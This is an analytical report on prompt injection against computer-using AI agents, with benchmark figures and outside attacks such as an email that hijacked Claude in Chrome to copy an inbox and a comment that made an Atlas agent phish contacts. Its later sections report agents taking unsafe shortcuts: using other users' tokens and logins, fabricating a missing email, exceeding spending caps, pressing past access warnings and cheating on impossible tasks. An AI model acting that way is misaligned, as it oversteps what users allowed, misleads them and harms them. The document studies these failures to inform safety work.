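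OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on its own copy of a public prompt injection competition, using scenarios that differed from GPT-Red's training scenarios. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. OpenAI didn't say how much time or how many tries each side had, so the gap may partly reflect GPT-Red's ability to keep trying. That ability would still help it find weaknesses in practice.

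Anthropic said in November 2025 that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks, but this result showed that eight months later this was no longer true of at least one substantial test. People are still needed for attacks that use images or develop over several turns, according to GMagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*. The weakness of automated testing on image attacks matters for agents that work from screenshots, since Brave had already shown that Comet could read nearly invisible text in one.

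GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI-run vending machine made by Andon Labs in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real machine, without full knowledge of the model and software behind it. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the machine order another item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A real attacker might also build a copy to practise on, though probably a less accurate one.

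OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Computer-using agents mostly face indirect injections. Sol failed 3.77% of the time on OpenAI's indirect tests, about 75 times as often as on the direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

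With GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. However, OpenAI used the same general approach to train Astra and to test it, so Astra will probably do better on OpenAI's tests than on attacks designed by other people. Those outside attacks give a better idea of how far its resistance extends.

### Claude in Chrome on an old test and a new one

Anthropic has published results for Claude in Chrome that compare the same model and safeguards on two sets of attacks. When the pilot started in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before new safeguards were added and 11.2% afterwards. In November, Anthropic introduced a stronger internal test, in which the attacker combined techniques already known to work, adapted to the agent's responses and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

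| Model | No added safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 while keeping the old safeguards would have cut the attack success rate from 10.7% to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4 and adding the new safeguards would have cut it to 2.0%. Anthropic then opened the extension to all Max subscribers, though it warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

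By August 2026, the test Anthropic had first developed for the pilot was no longer useful. No attack in it succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or the action classifier, so Anthropic retired it. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red teamers, and Opus 4.5 did much worse on it:

| Model | Safeguards | November 2025 test | August 2026 test |
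|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None added | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None added | Not tested | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Probes and action classifier | Not tested | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | Not tested | 0.3% |

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards rose from 1.4% to 16.7% on the new test, although neither the model nor its safeguards had become weaker. In November, the safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but on the new test they stopped only about one in twenty. An attack success rate therefore depends on the set of attacks used as well as on the model and its safeguards.

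Unlike in November, Anthropic also let Opus 4.5 reason at length before acting in the August test, and it used a better grader with fewer false positives. The grader would tend to lower the rate, so it can't explain the rise. Extended reasoning might contribute, since it raised the rate for the later Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in Anthropic's browser tests. But an effect of that size wouldn't even double the rate, which rose 12-fold for Opus 4.5 with its safeguards.

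The figures for Opus 4.8 also show that newer models aren't always harder to hijack. Its 31.5% comes from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, and the 17.6% for the older Opus 4.5 comes from the August post. If both figures were measured with the same attacks, as the documents' descriptions suggest, resistance got worse before it improved. More capable models weren't always more resistant either. Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of the time, against 0.93% for the less capable Sonnet 5.

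With both layers of safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) for Opus 4.8 and to zero for Mythos 5. The combined safeguards were therefore enough to protect even models that often followed the attacker's instructions. Containment should achieve this, but users lose that protection whenever the safeguards fail or are absent.

The 0% for Opus 5 also comes from 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out a true success rate above about 0.23% with 95% confidence. Attempts in the same scenario are related, though, so it is safer to count scenarios. None of the 129 was broken, but up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to an attacker with ten tries. The result is even weaker evidence about scenarios that differ from the ones Anthropic chose.

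### Attacks on desktop control

The 0% applies to browser use with auto mode, and the results of Anthropic's desktop control tests were less reassuring. In those tests, Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The system card includes results for probes but not for the action classifier. VentureBeat's figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 appear to come from an earlier version of the test, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 14.

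| Model, with extended reasoning | Success per attempt, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The models improved a great deal, but the probes made little difference to how many scenarios a persistent attacker could break. For Opus 4.8, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the attacker broke one more scenario than it did without them. The attacker had 200 tries per scenario, so it could still break a scenario when a smaller share of its attempts succeeded.

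Opus 5's average of 0.54% represents about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded in 7.5% of attempts there and never succeeded in the other 13 scenarios. If attempts within the weak scenario were independent, someone who knew about it would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries.

Because the results vary by scenario, an average can make a product seem safer than it is for an individual user. Someone whose work resembles the weak scenario gets little benefit from the agent's perfect record in the others. Attack success rates can also differ considerably by type of work. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded about 7% of the time in coding and about 31% in a browser.

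### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, so they can be roughly compared. The benchmark grew out of the public competition that OpenAI copied for GPT-Red. In that competition, people tried to hijack AI agents through content the agents read. The organisers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all.

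The first version of the benchmark has 28 new scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use. Its makers selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The attacks aim at serious harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making unwanted payments. OpenAI later reported results on a set of 1,810 attacks, which added some from April 2026.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, 1,130 attacks | Success within 15 attempts, 1,810 attacks |
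|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The two published figures for Opus 5 don't necessarily conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on the larger set, so the added attacks were probably harder to resist. Differences in settings may also have contributed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Comparisons between models are safest within a column, where Opus 5 was the most resistant.

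A rate within 15 attempts isn't the chance that one attack will work. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate *P* within 15 attempts would correspond to a rate per attempt of

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/15).

This gives about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra on the larger set. Sol's results on the smaller set show that the assumption is wrong. A single attack succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38% of scenarios, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Successes cluster in weak scenarios, as they did with Opus 5 on the desktop, and repeated successes in the same scenario don't add to the number of scenarios broken.

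Because of this clustering, the formula probably underestimates the rate per attempt. On the smaller set it would give 1.5% for Sol, about half the measured rate. An older Gray Swan test shows the same pattern. A single strong attack got past Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 100 would be nearly certain, but the measured success rate within 100 attempts was 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

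Astra also resisted Gray Swan's attacks, but its improvement over Sol was much smaller there than in OpenAI's internal tests. The attack success rate fell 18-fold on OpenAI's indirect tests but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. Part of the difference arises because one test counts single attempts and the other counts 15, but rates converted to account for this still suggest only a three- to fourfold reduction.

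The two tests even ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average success | Gray Swan, success within 15 of 1,130 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The differences between models on OpenAI's tests are small, so the ranking may mean little. But someone who chose Luna for its low failure rate on those tests would have picked the model that failed most often against Gray Swan's attacks.

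The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks, and Anthropic warns that such collections can give "a false sense of security" because a model may resist familiar methods and still be vulnerable to new ones. The collection also favours attacks that work on many models, so it could miss a weakness specific to one model. The results combine coding, tool use and computer use, so they don't separately measure the risk to an agent working on a screen.

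### The dispute over a permanent solution

The results for Opus 5 persuaded some people that a solution was close. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the 0% browser result with OpenAI's more pessimistic view. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The best argument for this optimism is that Anthropic gave its attackers advantages that criminals usually lack. In its adaptive tests, attackers could make many attempts and tune them to the exact scenarios. A criminal may not know which model or safeguards a victim uses, and repeated failures could expose the attack.

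OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams that target people. The results for Opus 5, which came seven months later, don't refute this, because the attacks in a finished test can't adapt to published defences as criminals do. Anthropic had previously paid outsiders to attack its latest models in live contests, which address this problem better than a fixed test, but it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it released the model.

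Schneier (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that companies are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied that the proof Schneier relied on was about jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and that a different kind of model might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't make existing agents safer.

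Two attacks by the security company Zenity show how much can go wrong outside a company's own tests. Zenity's *Claude in Chrome* describes an email that hijacked the extension when the user asked for a summary of recent messages. The researchers copied the user's inbox, gave themselves access to every file in the user's Google Drive, and took over accounts on other services. The attack began even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. The user saw an approval request for the Drive access, but it looked like a reasonable plan for the task.

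Zenity reported the attack on 27 December 2025, about a month after Anthropic published the 1.4% rate. Anthropic's reporting service closed the report a month later as "informative", a label for useful information that doesn't call for an immediate fix. Anthropic also ruled a second report, on account takeover, ineligible for its disclosure programme. When Zenity published its findings in 2026, it said the weaknesses persisted.

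Zenity gave no success rate, and its reports to Anthropic came well before the August 2026 safeguards. Anthropic's August post doesn't mention the attack, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 with auto mode would stop it. The action classifier might flag the sharing of every file because it has nothing to do with summarising email. It would be less likely to flag the harmful step if that step looked like a routine part of the task, which is how Zenity disguised it.

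Zenity's other attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains how a single comment on a social media post could redirect the agent while it carried out a harmless request. In one demonstration, the agent sent phishing messages to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, it changed the delivery address on the user's Amazon account and bypassed a restriction meant to stop it from placing an order. Zenity reported the attack to OpenAI in January 2026, after OpenAI's December update. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but according to SecurityWeek there was no easy fix, because the attack used the agent's basic ability to read one site and act on another.

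Auto mode has also failed an outside test. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which summarises a post by Willison, reports an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that worked 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the 0% in Anthropic's browser test, because coding and browsing give attackers different opportunities. But it shows that an attacker can sometimes find a reliable way past the same kind of safeguard, even with a model that performed very well on average.

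The models themselves have kept improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests. But in tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, so better resistance to hidden instructions does not necessarily make a model stricter about user requests.

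An attack that works only 0.3% of the time would hijack about 300 of every 100,000 agents that read it. In December 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out where possible and give it narrow tasks, much as it had at launch.

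## Unsafe shortcuts taken to finish a task

An agent may also break a rule to finish the user's task, even when nobody has attacked it. Suppose a user asks for a sales report, but the agent can't access it. The agent can stop and say so, or it can sign in with a colleague's password it noticed in another window. Using the password is an unsafe shortcut because it serves the user's real goal by a means that common sense rules out.

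### How a shortcut differs from the other failures

A shortcut differs from an honest mistake in what the agent knows. An agent that deletes a colleague's files because it takes them for the user's own has made a mistake, but one that has seen the colleague's name on the folder and deletes the files anyway to free up space has taken a shortcut. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*. They treat clicking Delete instead of Save as a general mistake, which a more capable agent would stop making, and study only cases in which the agent makes a coordinated effort towards the harmful step. Their category is wider than unsafe shortcuts because it includes agents that misunderstand a vague request and then deliberately do the wrong thing.

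Researchers mostly judge what an agent knew by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. This evidence is imperfect because the text may not reflect what drove the action, and Jones and colleagues had no such text from Operator.

In a prompt injection, the agent serves an attacker's goal instead of the user's. An agent can also make an unapproved purchase without meeting any barrier. Fowler's account held a valid card, and the egg order went through normally. It would have been a shortcut if the shop had declined his card and the agent had paid with someone else's.

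### Robot checks, missing emails and found logins

In July 2025, a Reddit user posted screenshots of ChatGPT agent ticking an "I am not a robot" box on what appeared to be a link-conversion site, Futurism reported. The box was part of a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep automated visitors out. Ticking it was an unsafe shortcut, though a minor one, unless the site accepts agents, because the statement is about whoever clicks the box, even when an agent is working for a person. The agent could have handed the browser to the user for that click, as Operator did for passwords.

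OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) lists more than two dozen articles about the event, but the story is based on the Reddit screenshots. No one independently confirmed the story or reported any harm, and one attempt to reproduce the behaviour failed. The screenshots are evidence that the agent could bypass a CAPTCHA, but they don't show how often it did.

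Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that when a test task required the model to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it. This was an honest mistake if the model believed it had seen the email, but a shortcut if it noticed the email was missing and made up a replacement, because a user who asks for an email to be forwarded doesn't want a fabricated one. Anthropic classed such cases as "over-eagerness", meaning that the model worked around a problem without asking for approval.

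Anthropic's staff also saw the model use logins that nobody had given it. In one clear shortcut, it needed access to GitHub, found a misplaced access token, which works like a password, and used it although it had identified the token as another user's. In another case, staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on a computer, and it used a Slack login it found there to post a question in a public channel from the user's account. The permissions arguably covered everything stored on the machine, but most people would expect an agent to ask before posting under their name, so this was probably a shortcut too.

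### The record of the first previews

Very few unsafe shortcuts were recorded in the first previews. The mishaps that Anthropic described in October 2024, a lost screen recording and a break to look at photos of Yellowstone, did nothing to advance the user's task. The serious errors that OpenAI found in Operator before release, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient and putting the wrong date on a medication reminder, look like ordinary mistakes. The CAPTCHA screenshots appeared after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent as a full product rather than a preview. In February 2026, Jones and colleagues still described exploration of the wider problem as "largely anecdotal".

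### Blind goal-directedness

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied a tendency that lies behind many shortcuts. They call it blind goal-directedness, a bias towards pursuing the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on OSWorld's desktop, divided equally among three patterns:

- A harmless instruction leads to harmful content. For example, the user asks the agent to post the text of a file, which turns out to contain a threat.
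- The instruction leaves out something important, so the agent has to guess, investigate or ask.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible, such as turning off the firewall to improve security.

The researchers gave nine models up to 15 steps per task and recorded whether each agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it succeeded. On average, agents set out to do it in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%.

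An agent that posts the threatening text is following the user's instructions and failing to see a problem with them, so these rates don't measure unsafe shortcuts. The tasks with missing details come closest, because there the agent chose the questionable step itself. Agents invented email addresses and transfer amounts, and in one example an agent assumed that the user had a disability to reduce a tax bill. In this group, agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 74.0% of tasks and completed it in 42.6%. The researchers had refined all the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the rates would be much lower in a random sample of everyday requests.

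An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the runs. Three of the researchers labelled 48 of them by hand, and the judge's labels matched their majority verdicts 93.75% of the time. It flagged every case of blind pursuit in the sample, but about one in eleven of the runs it flagged was a false positive. All 48 runs came from GPT-4.1, so the judge's accuracy on other models is less certain.

Some agents recognised the problem and continued anyway. One wrote that giving everyone access to the user's files was insecure and recommended a safer setting, then gave everyone access. Many agents could evidently behave better than they did by default, since instructions to stop and reflect before each step reduced Claude Opus 4's rate of blind pursuit from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%.

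### OS-Harm and its successors

OS-Harm, an earlier 2025 benchmark, covers harmful requests from users, prompt injection, and misbehaviour by the model itself. Only the misbehaviour tasks are relevant to shortcuts, and Shayegani and colleagues say these concern occasional mistakes caused by limited ability or flawed reasoning. OS-Harm's main legacy is its use of AI judges for scoring. It argues that fixed rules can't anticipate everything an agent might do on a desktop.

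Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, adopted OS-Harm's definition of harm for a benchmark called OS-BLIND. An action is harmful if it violates typical acceptable-use policies or compromises security, privacy or data integrity. All 300 tasks begin with an innocent instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of them, and most of the agents tested exceeded 90%. Across six agents, the average rate was 3.8 times their average on OS-Harm. Some of this gap is expected, because OS-Harm includes openly harmful requests that an agent can refuse at once.

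An agent failed an OS-BLIND task if it caused harm in any of three runs, so Claude's 73.0% probably overstates the risk in a single run. Its rate per run would be about 35% if every task were equally dangerous and the runs were independent, and 73% if the same tasks went wrong every time. The true rate is probably between the two.

Many of the tasks also test something other than shortcuts. In 64 of them the danger is a phishing page, and 50 use misleading pop-ups, which belong with prompt injection. In the other main group, the agent's own actions cause harm, such as sending a document that contains confidential logins to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 62.4% on these tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 40.4%. These figures are well supported, because human experts labelled all 250 tasks that used an AI judge, for two different agents. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance,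 1 is perfect), was 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for the other.

Ding and colleagues found that models mostly showed caution in the first few steps and rarely did so again later. This matters for shortcuts because an agent usually meets the obstacle that might lead it to take one only after it has started work.

Jones and colleagues searched for harmful behaviour more aggressively. Their program, AutoElicit, has a language model reword an ordinary OSWorld task so that it still sounds innocent but leaves more room for harm. AutoElicit then runs the agent and revises the wording, up to ten times. In one example, the user wanted a single account with limited privileges, but the agent weakened login security for the whole machine.

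AutoElicit got Operator to do something harmful from 81.6% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 67.8% in tasks involving several programs. The original versions of those tasks had caused no harm in five runs each, though that is only weak evidence that they were safe. The percentages therefore measure how often an extensive search finds harmful behavior, and an ordinary user would see harm much less often.

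AutoElicit's judge was less reliable than the others. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the detections they checked and agreed with 98% of its harmless ratings. In one set of severe cases, their review reduced the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 93.3% to 56.7%.

### Harm that the agent has noticed

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did not need a judge for its main results. In a typical task from the benchmark, also called SEAM, someone asks the agent to book a spa session for a guest. One page lists the session as a hot tub at 40°C, and another records that the guest is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The booking site's log shows whether the agent confirmed the session. Each of the 600 tasks also has a safe version, in this case with cooler water, to test whether the agent can do the work at all.

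| Agent and setting | Harmful bookings confirmed | Safe versions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high effort | 47.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high effort | 17.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 78.4% |

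The OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never made the harmful booking, but for some this was partly because they didn't finish the task. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol usually looped until it ran out of steps. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped without booking in about a fifth of the safe versions.

An agent that sees the conflict between the two pages and books anyway is much closer to taking a shortcut than one that mistakenly never connects them, and the agents' written reasoning gives some idea of which happened. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the harmful booking in 78.0% of runs, and in nearly 99% of those it never mentioned the guest's condition. With reasoning, the rate fell to 51.9%, but in at least 63% of the harmful runs the model wrote down the conflict before confirming. It therefore identified the danger and went ahead in about a third of all runs with reasoning. Much of the remaining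 harm was no longer a simple failure to notice the conflict, though the size of this change is uncertain because a model may notice something without writing it down.

Agents also ignored plain limits unrelated to safety. The researchers replaced some of the health warnings with a spending cap shown only on the screen. A DeepSeek model exceeded the cap in every run without reasoning and in 92.6% of runs with it. Even when the user stated the cap, the model exceeded it in 61.0% of runs without reasoning and 38.5% of runs with it.

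### Over-eagerness in Claude's system cards

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on desktop tasks designed to be impossible to complete as intended, and planted an obviously unwanted way to finish them, such as a login the model could take without asking. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to use the planted option, but it found other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models did. For example, it wrote an email that was missing, and it created a missing code repository so that it could label an issue there.

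Telling the model not to take these shortcuts didn't stop it, which Anthropic called concerning because earlier models had responded to such instructions. Instructions did help on impossible coding tasks, where Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time by default and 23% when the prompt asked it to report the problem instead. Based on separate tests of harmful requests, Anthropic suspected that its standard training is less effective when a model works through a graphical interface. That would explain why the model's conduct improved in code and got worse on the desktop.

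Later models take unsafe shortcuts less often but have not stopped. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside digest of Anthropic's results, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24% of graphical tests under neutral instructions, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so in 13.3%. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal workings that it is aware, while acting, that these actions are transgressive. If so, better knowledge of the rules would not prevent them, because they are not honest mistakes.

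The following month, Anthropic reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in Claude Opus 5. That is compatible with the old ones persisting.

### Pressing on past access warnings

OpenAI tested the same tendency in a simulated workplace, starting each run just after the model had met an obstacle such as an access-denied error or a content restriction. The model was supposed to respect the warning. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

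In OpenAI's test, Astra went ahead in nearly one run in five. OpenAI created the test after training Astra, so it can't have been part of the model's training. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off its other safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the model. The test is therefore better evidence of how the model tends to behave than of how much harm users would suffer.

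In OpenAI's broader workplace tests, by contrast, Sol circumvented a restriction only 0.4% of the time, even without the confirmation policy. Those tasks also contained many traps, but each had a safe way to finish. The tests differ in other ways too, so the gap between 0.4% and 64% isn't a precise measure of how much this matters. But it does suggest that an agent is far more likely to take an unsafe shortcut when it has no safe way to finish, and that a test in which every task can be completed safely will mostly miss the problem.

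When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed. OpenAI described such behaviour as very rare overall.

### Whether early agents were too weak to take shortcuts

The first previews may have recorded so few unsafe shortcuts because the agents rarely got far enough to take one, not because they showed restraint. To take a shortcut, an agent has to understand the task, reach an obstacle and have the skill to get around it. Anthropic's first model failed most OSWorld tasks, and Operator couldn't reliably copy an access key, which would also have made it hard to misuse one.

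BLIND-ACT measures intention and completion separately, so it can be used to test this argument. The last column below shows the completion rate divided by the intention rate.

| Model | Set out to do it | Completed it | Completed, as a share of intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
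| Operator's model, API version | 73.3% | 43.3% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

The two small models tried to take harmful actions about as often as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but completed the fewest because they usually failed. The same effect appears in SEAM, where the small agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B made 45.8% of the harmful bookings and the larger OpenCUA-32B made 82.2%. UI-TARS also completed only 60.0% of the safe versions, compared with 98.7% for OpenCUA. Dividing each agent's harmful rate by its safe rate gives 76% and 83%, which removes most of the difference.

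The argument is less convincing for Operator. The API version of its model completed 43.3% of the undesirable actions in BLIND-ACT, more than either Claude model, and AutoElicit drew harmful behaviour from Operator in most of its attempts. Operator could therefore fail in this way when given suitable tasks. OpenAI's 100 everyday prompts may have contained few obstacles worth getting round. Weakness is a more convincing explanation for Anthropic's first model, which was much less capable, but none of these studies tested it.

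More capable agents do not always take more unsafe shortcuts. Opus 4.6 was more over-eager than its less capable predecessors, but Astra, which is more capable than Sol, continued past far fewer warnings than Sol did. Every run in OpenAI's test began at an obstacle, so Astra's result can't be due to running into fewer obstacles, as a stronger agent might in ordinary work.

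## Whether the previews brought the failures to light

The companies' reasons for starting small form an argument with four premises:

- Real use shows failures that internal tests miss. Anthropic wrote when it announced its Chrome pilot that "internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse".
- A small release keeps the harm small. "To ensure a safe and iterative rollout, we are starting small," OpenAI wrote of Operator.
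- What a company learns reaches later models and safeguards. Anthropic planned to use the Chrome pilot to "refine our prompt injection classifiers and our underlying models".
- Releasing an agent while models are weak is safer than waiting. In October 2024, Anthropic judged it "likely better to introduce computer use now", so that it could start on safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

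Staged release is older than computer-using agents. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Each stage released a larger model, whereas the agent previews mainly added users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists staged release to limited groups among the ways to reduce risk.

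Some of the premises could be true even if others are false. A preview that revealed nothing new could still keep a bad product away from most people, but there would be no lessons to pass on.

### Failures the companies already knew about

The launch documents had already described most of what went wrong in the previews. Anthropic's announcement of its first beta covered prompt injection, missed notifications and a stray click that ruined a recording. OpenAI used the example of buying the wrong shoes to explain why Operator needed to ask for confirmation, and its testers had already seen the agent order the wrong food and set a reminder for the wrong date. When Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tried Operator, it got a date wrong on a calendar, confirming a weakness with calendars that OpenAI had named in its launch post.

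Something like the egg purchase was predictable from OpenAI's own figures. Before launch, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If the cases are independent, there is an 81% chance that it skips at least one confirmation over 20 such tasks.

But in the purchase, a known gap in confirmations led to a real loss, and OpenAI said it was tightening the rules in response. Operator also made a narrower mistake when it took a question for an order. The 92% figure doesn't measure how often that happens, so the preview may have revealed this problem, unless OpenAI had already seen it in private.

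A tester with a saved card might have found the same thing. But OpenAI had advised its outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, which would have discouraged them from letting the agent use a working card in a shop. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) gives a more general reason to expect surprises after release. Some risks arise only when a model interacts with other systems and organisations, in a setting less constrained than a test.

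Attacks provide the best evidence that real use reveals something new. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble the tricks swindlers use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one that posed as routine office email and worked in half of OpenAI's tests. Filters that sort text into malicious and harmless usually miss such attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie.

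OpenAI therefore put more effort into limiting what a deceived agent can do. A safeguard called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. The same mechanism covers web navigation in Atlas. However, the example was an attack on ChatGPT, a mass-market product, and outside researchers reported it, so it is good evidence that developers learn from use but not that they learn from a small preview.

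### What a small group can detect

A pilot with 1,000 users is much better at revealing ordinary mistakes than attacks. Suppose each user gives the agent one task a day and the agent makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of tasks, roughly the rate OpenAI's figures for Operator imply with safeguards on. The pilot would produce about five serious mistakes a day, and the company would soon hear about some of them.

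Anthropic kept its Chrome pilot at 1,000 users for three weeks before expanding it. If one user in 10,000 came across a hidden instruction each month, the chance that any pilot user would meet one in that time would be about 7%. The one-in-10,000 rate is only an illustration, but the real rate may well be low for a new product, since criminals have little reason to write attacks for an agent that few people use. A pilot with no successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that the agent can resist them.

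Security researchers partly make up for this, because they attack products that criminals ignore. Johann Rehberger got past Operator's protections within weeks of its launch. But their work can't show which attacks criminals will choose once the product is popular.

The known losses from the first previews were small, partly because the number of users was limited. Anthropic also asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites. These precautions reduced the possible harm, but they also kept the pilot away from the systems and sites where a failure would matter most.

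Keeping a pilot safe can conflict with learning from it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) points out that a pilot has to resemble the intended use to be informative, which exposes people to some of the risk being studied. The results may also fail to carry over to new settings. People who pay at least $100 a month for early access to an AI agent and have read the warnings may supervise it more closely than an office worker whose employer installed it.

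A limited release is most useful after something has gone wrong. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that when a provider hosts the system and restricts access, it can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. Operator fit this description well, since OpenAI hosted both the model and the browser. Stability AI also began with a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, and the company lost control over who could use them.

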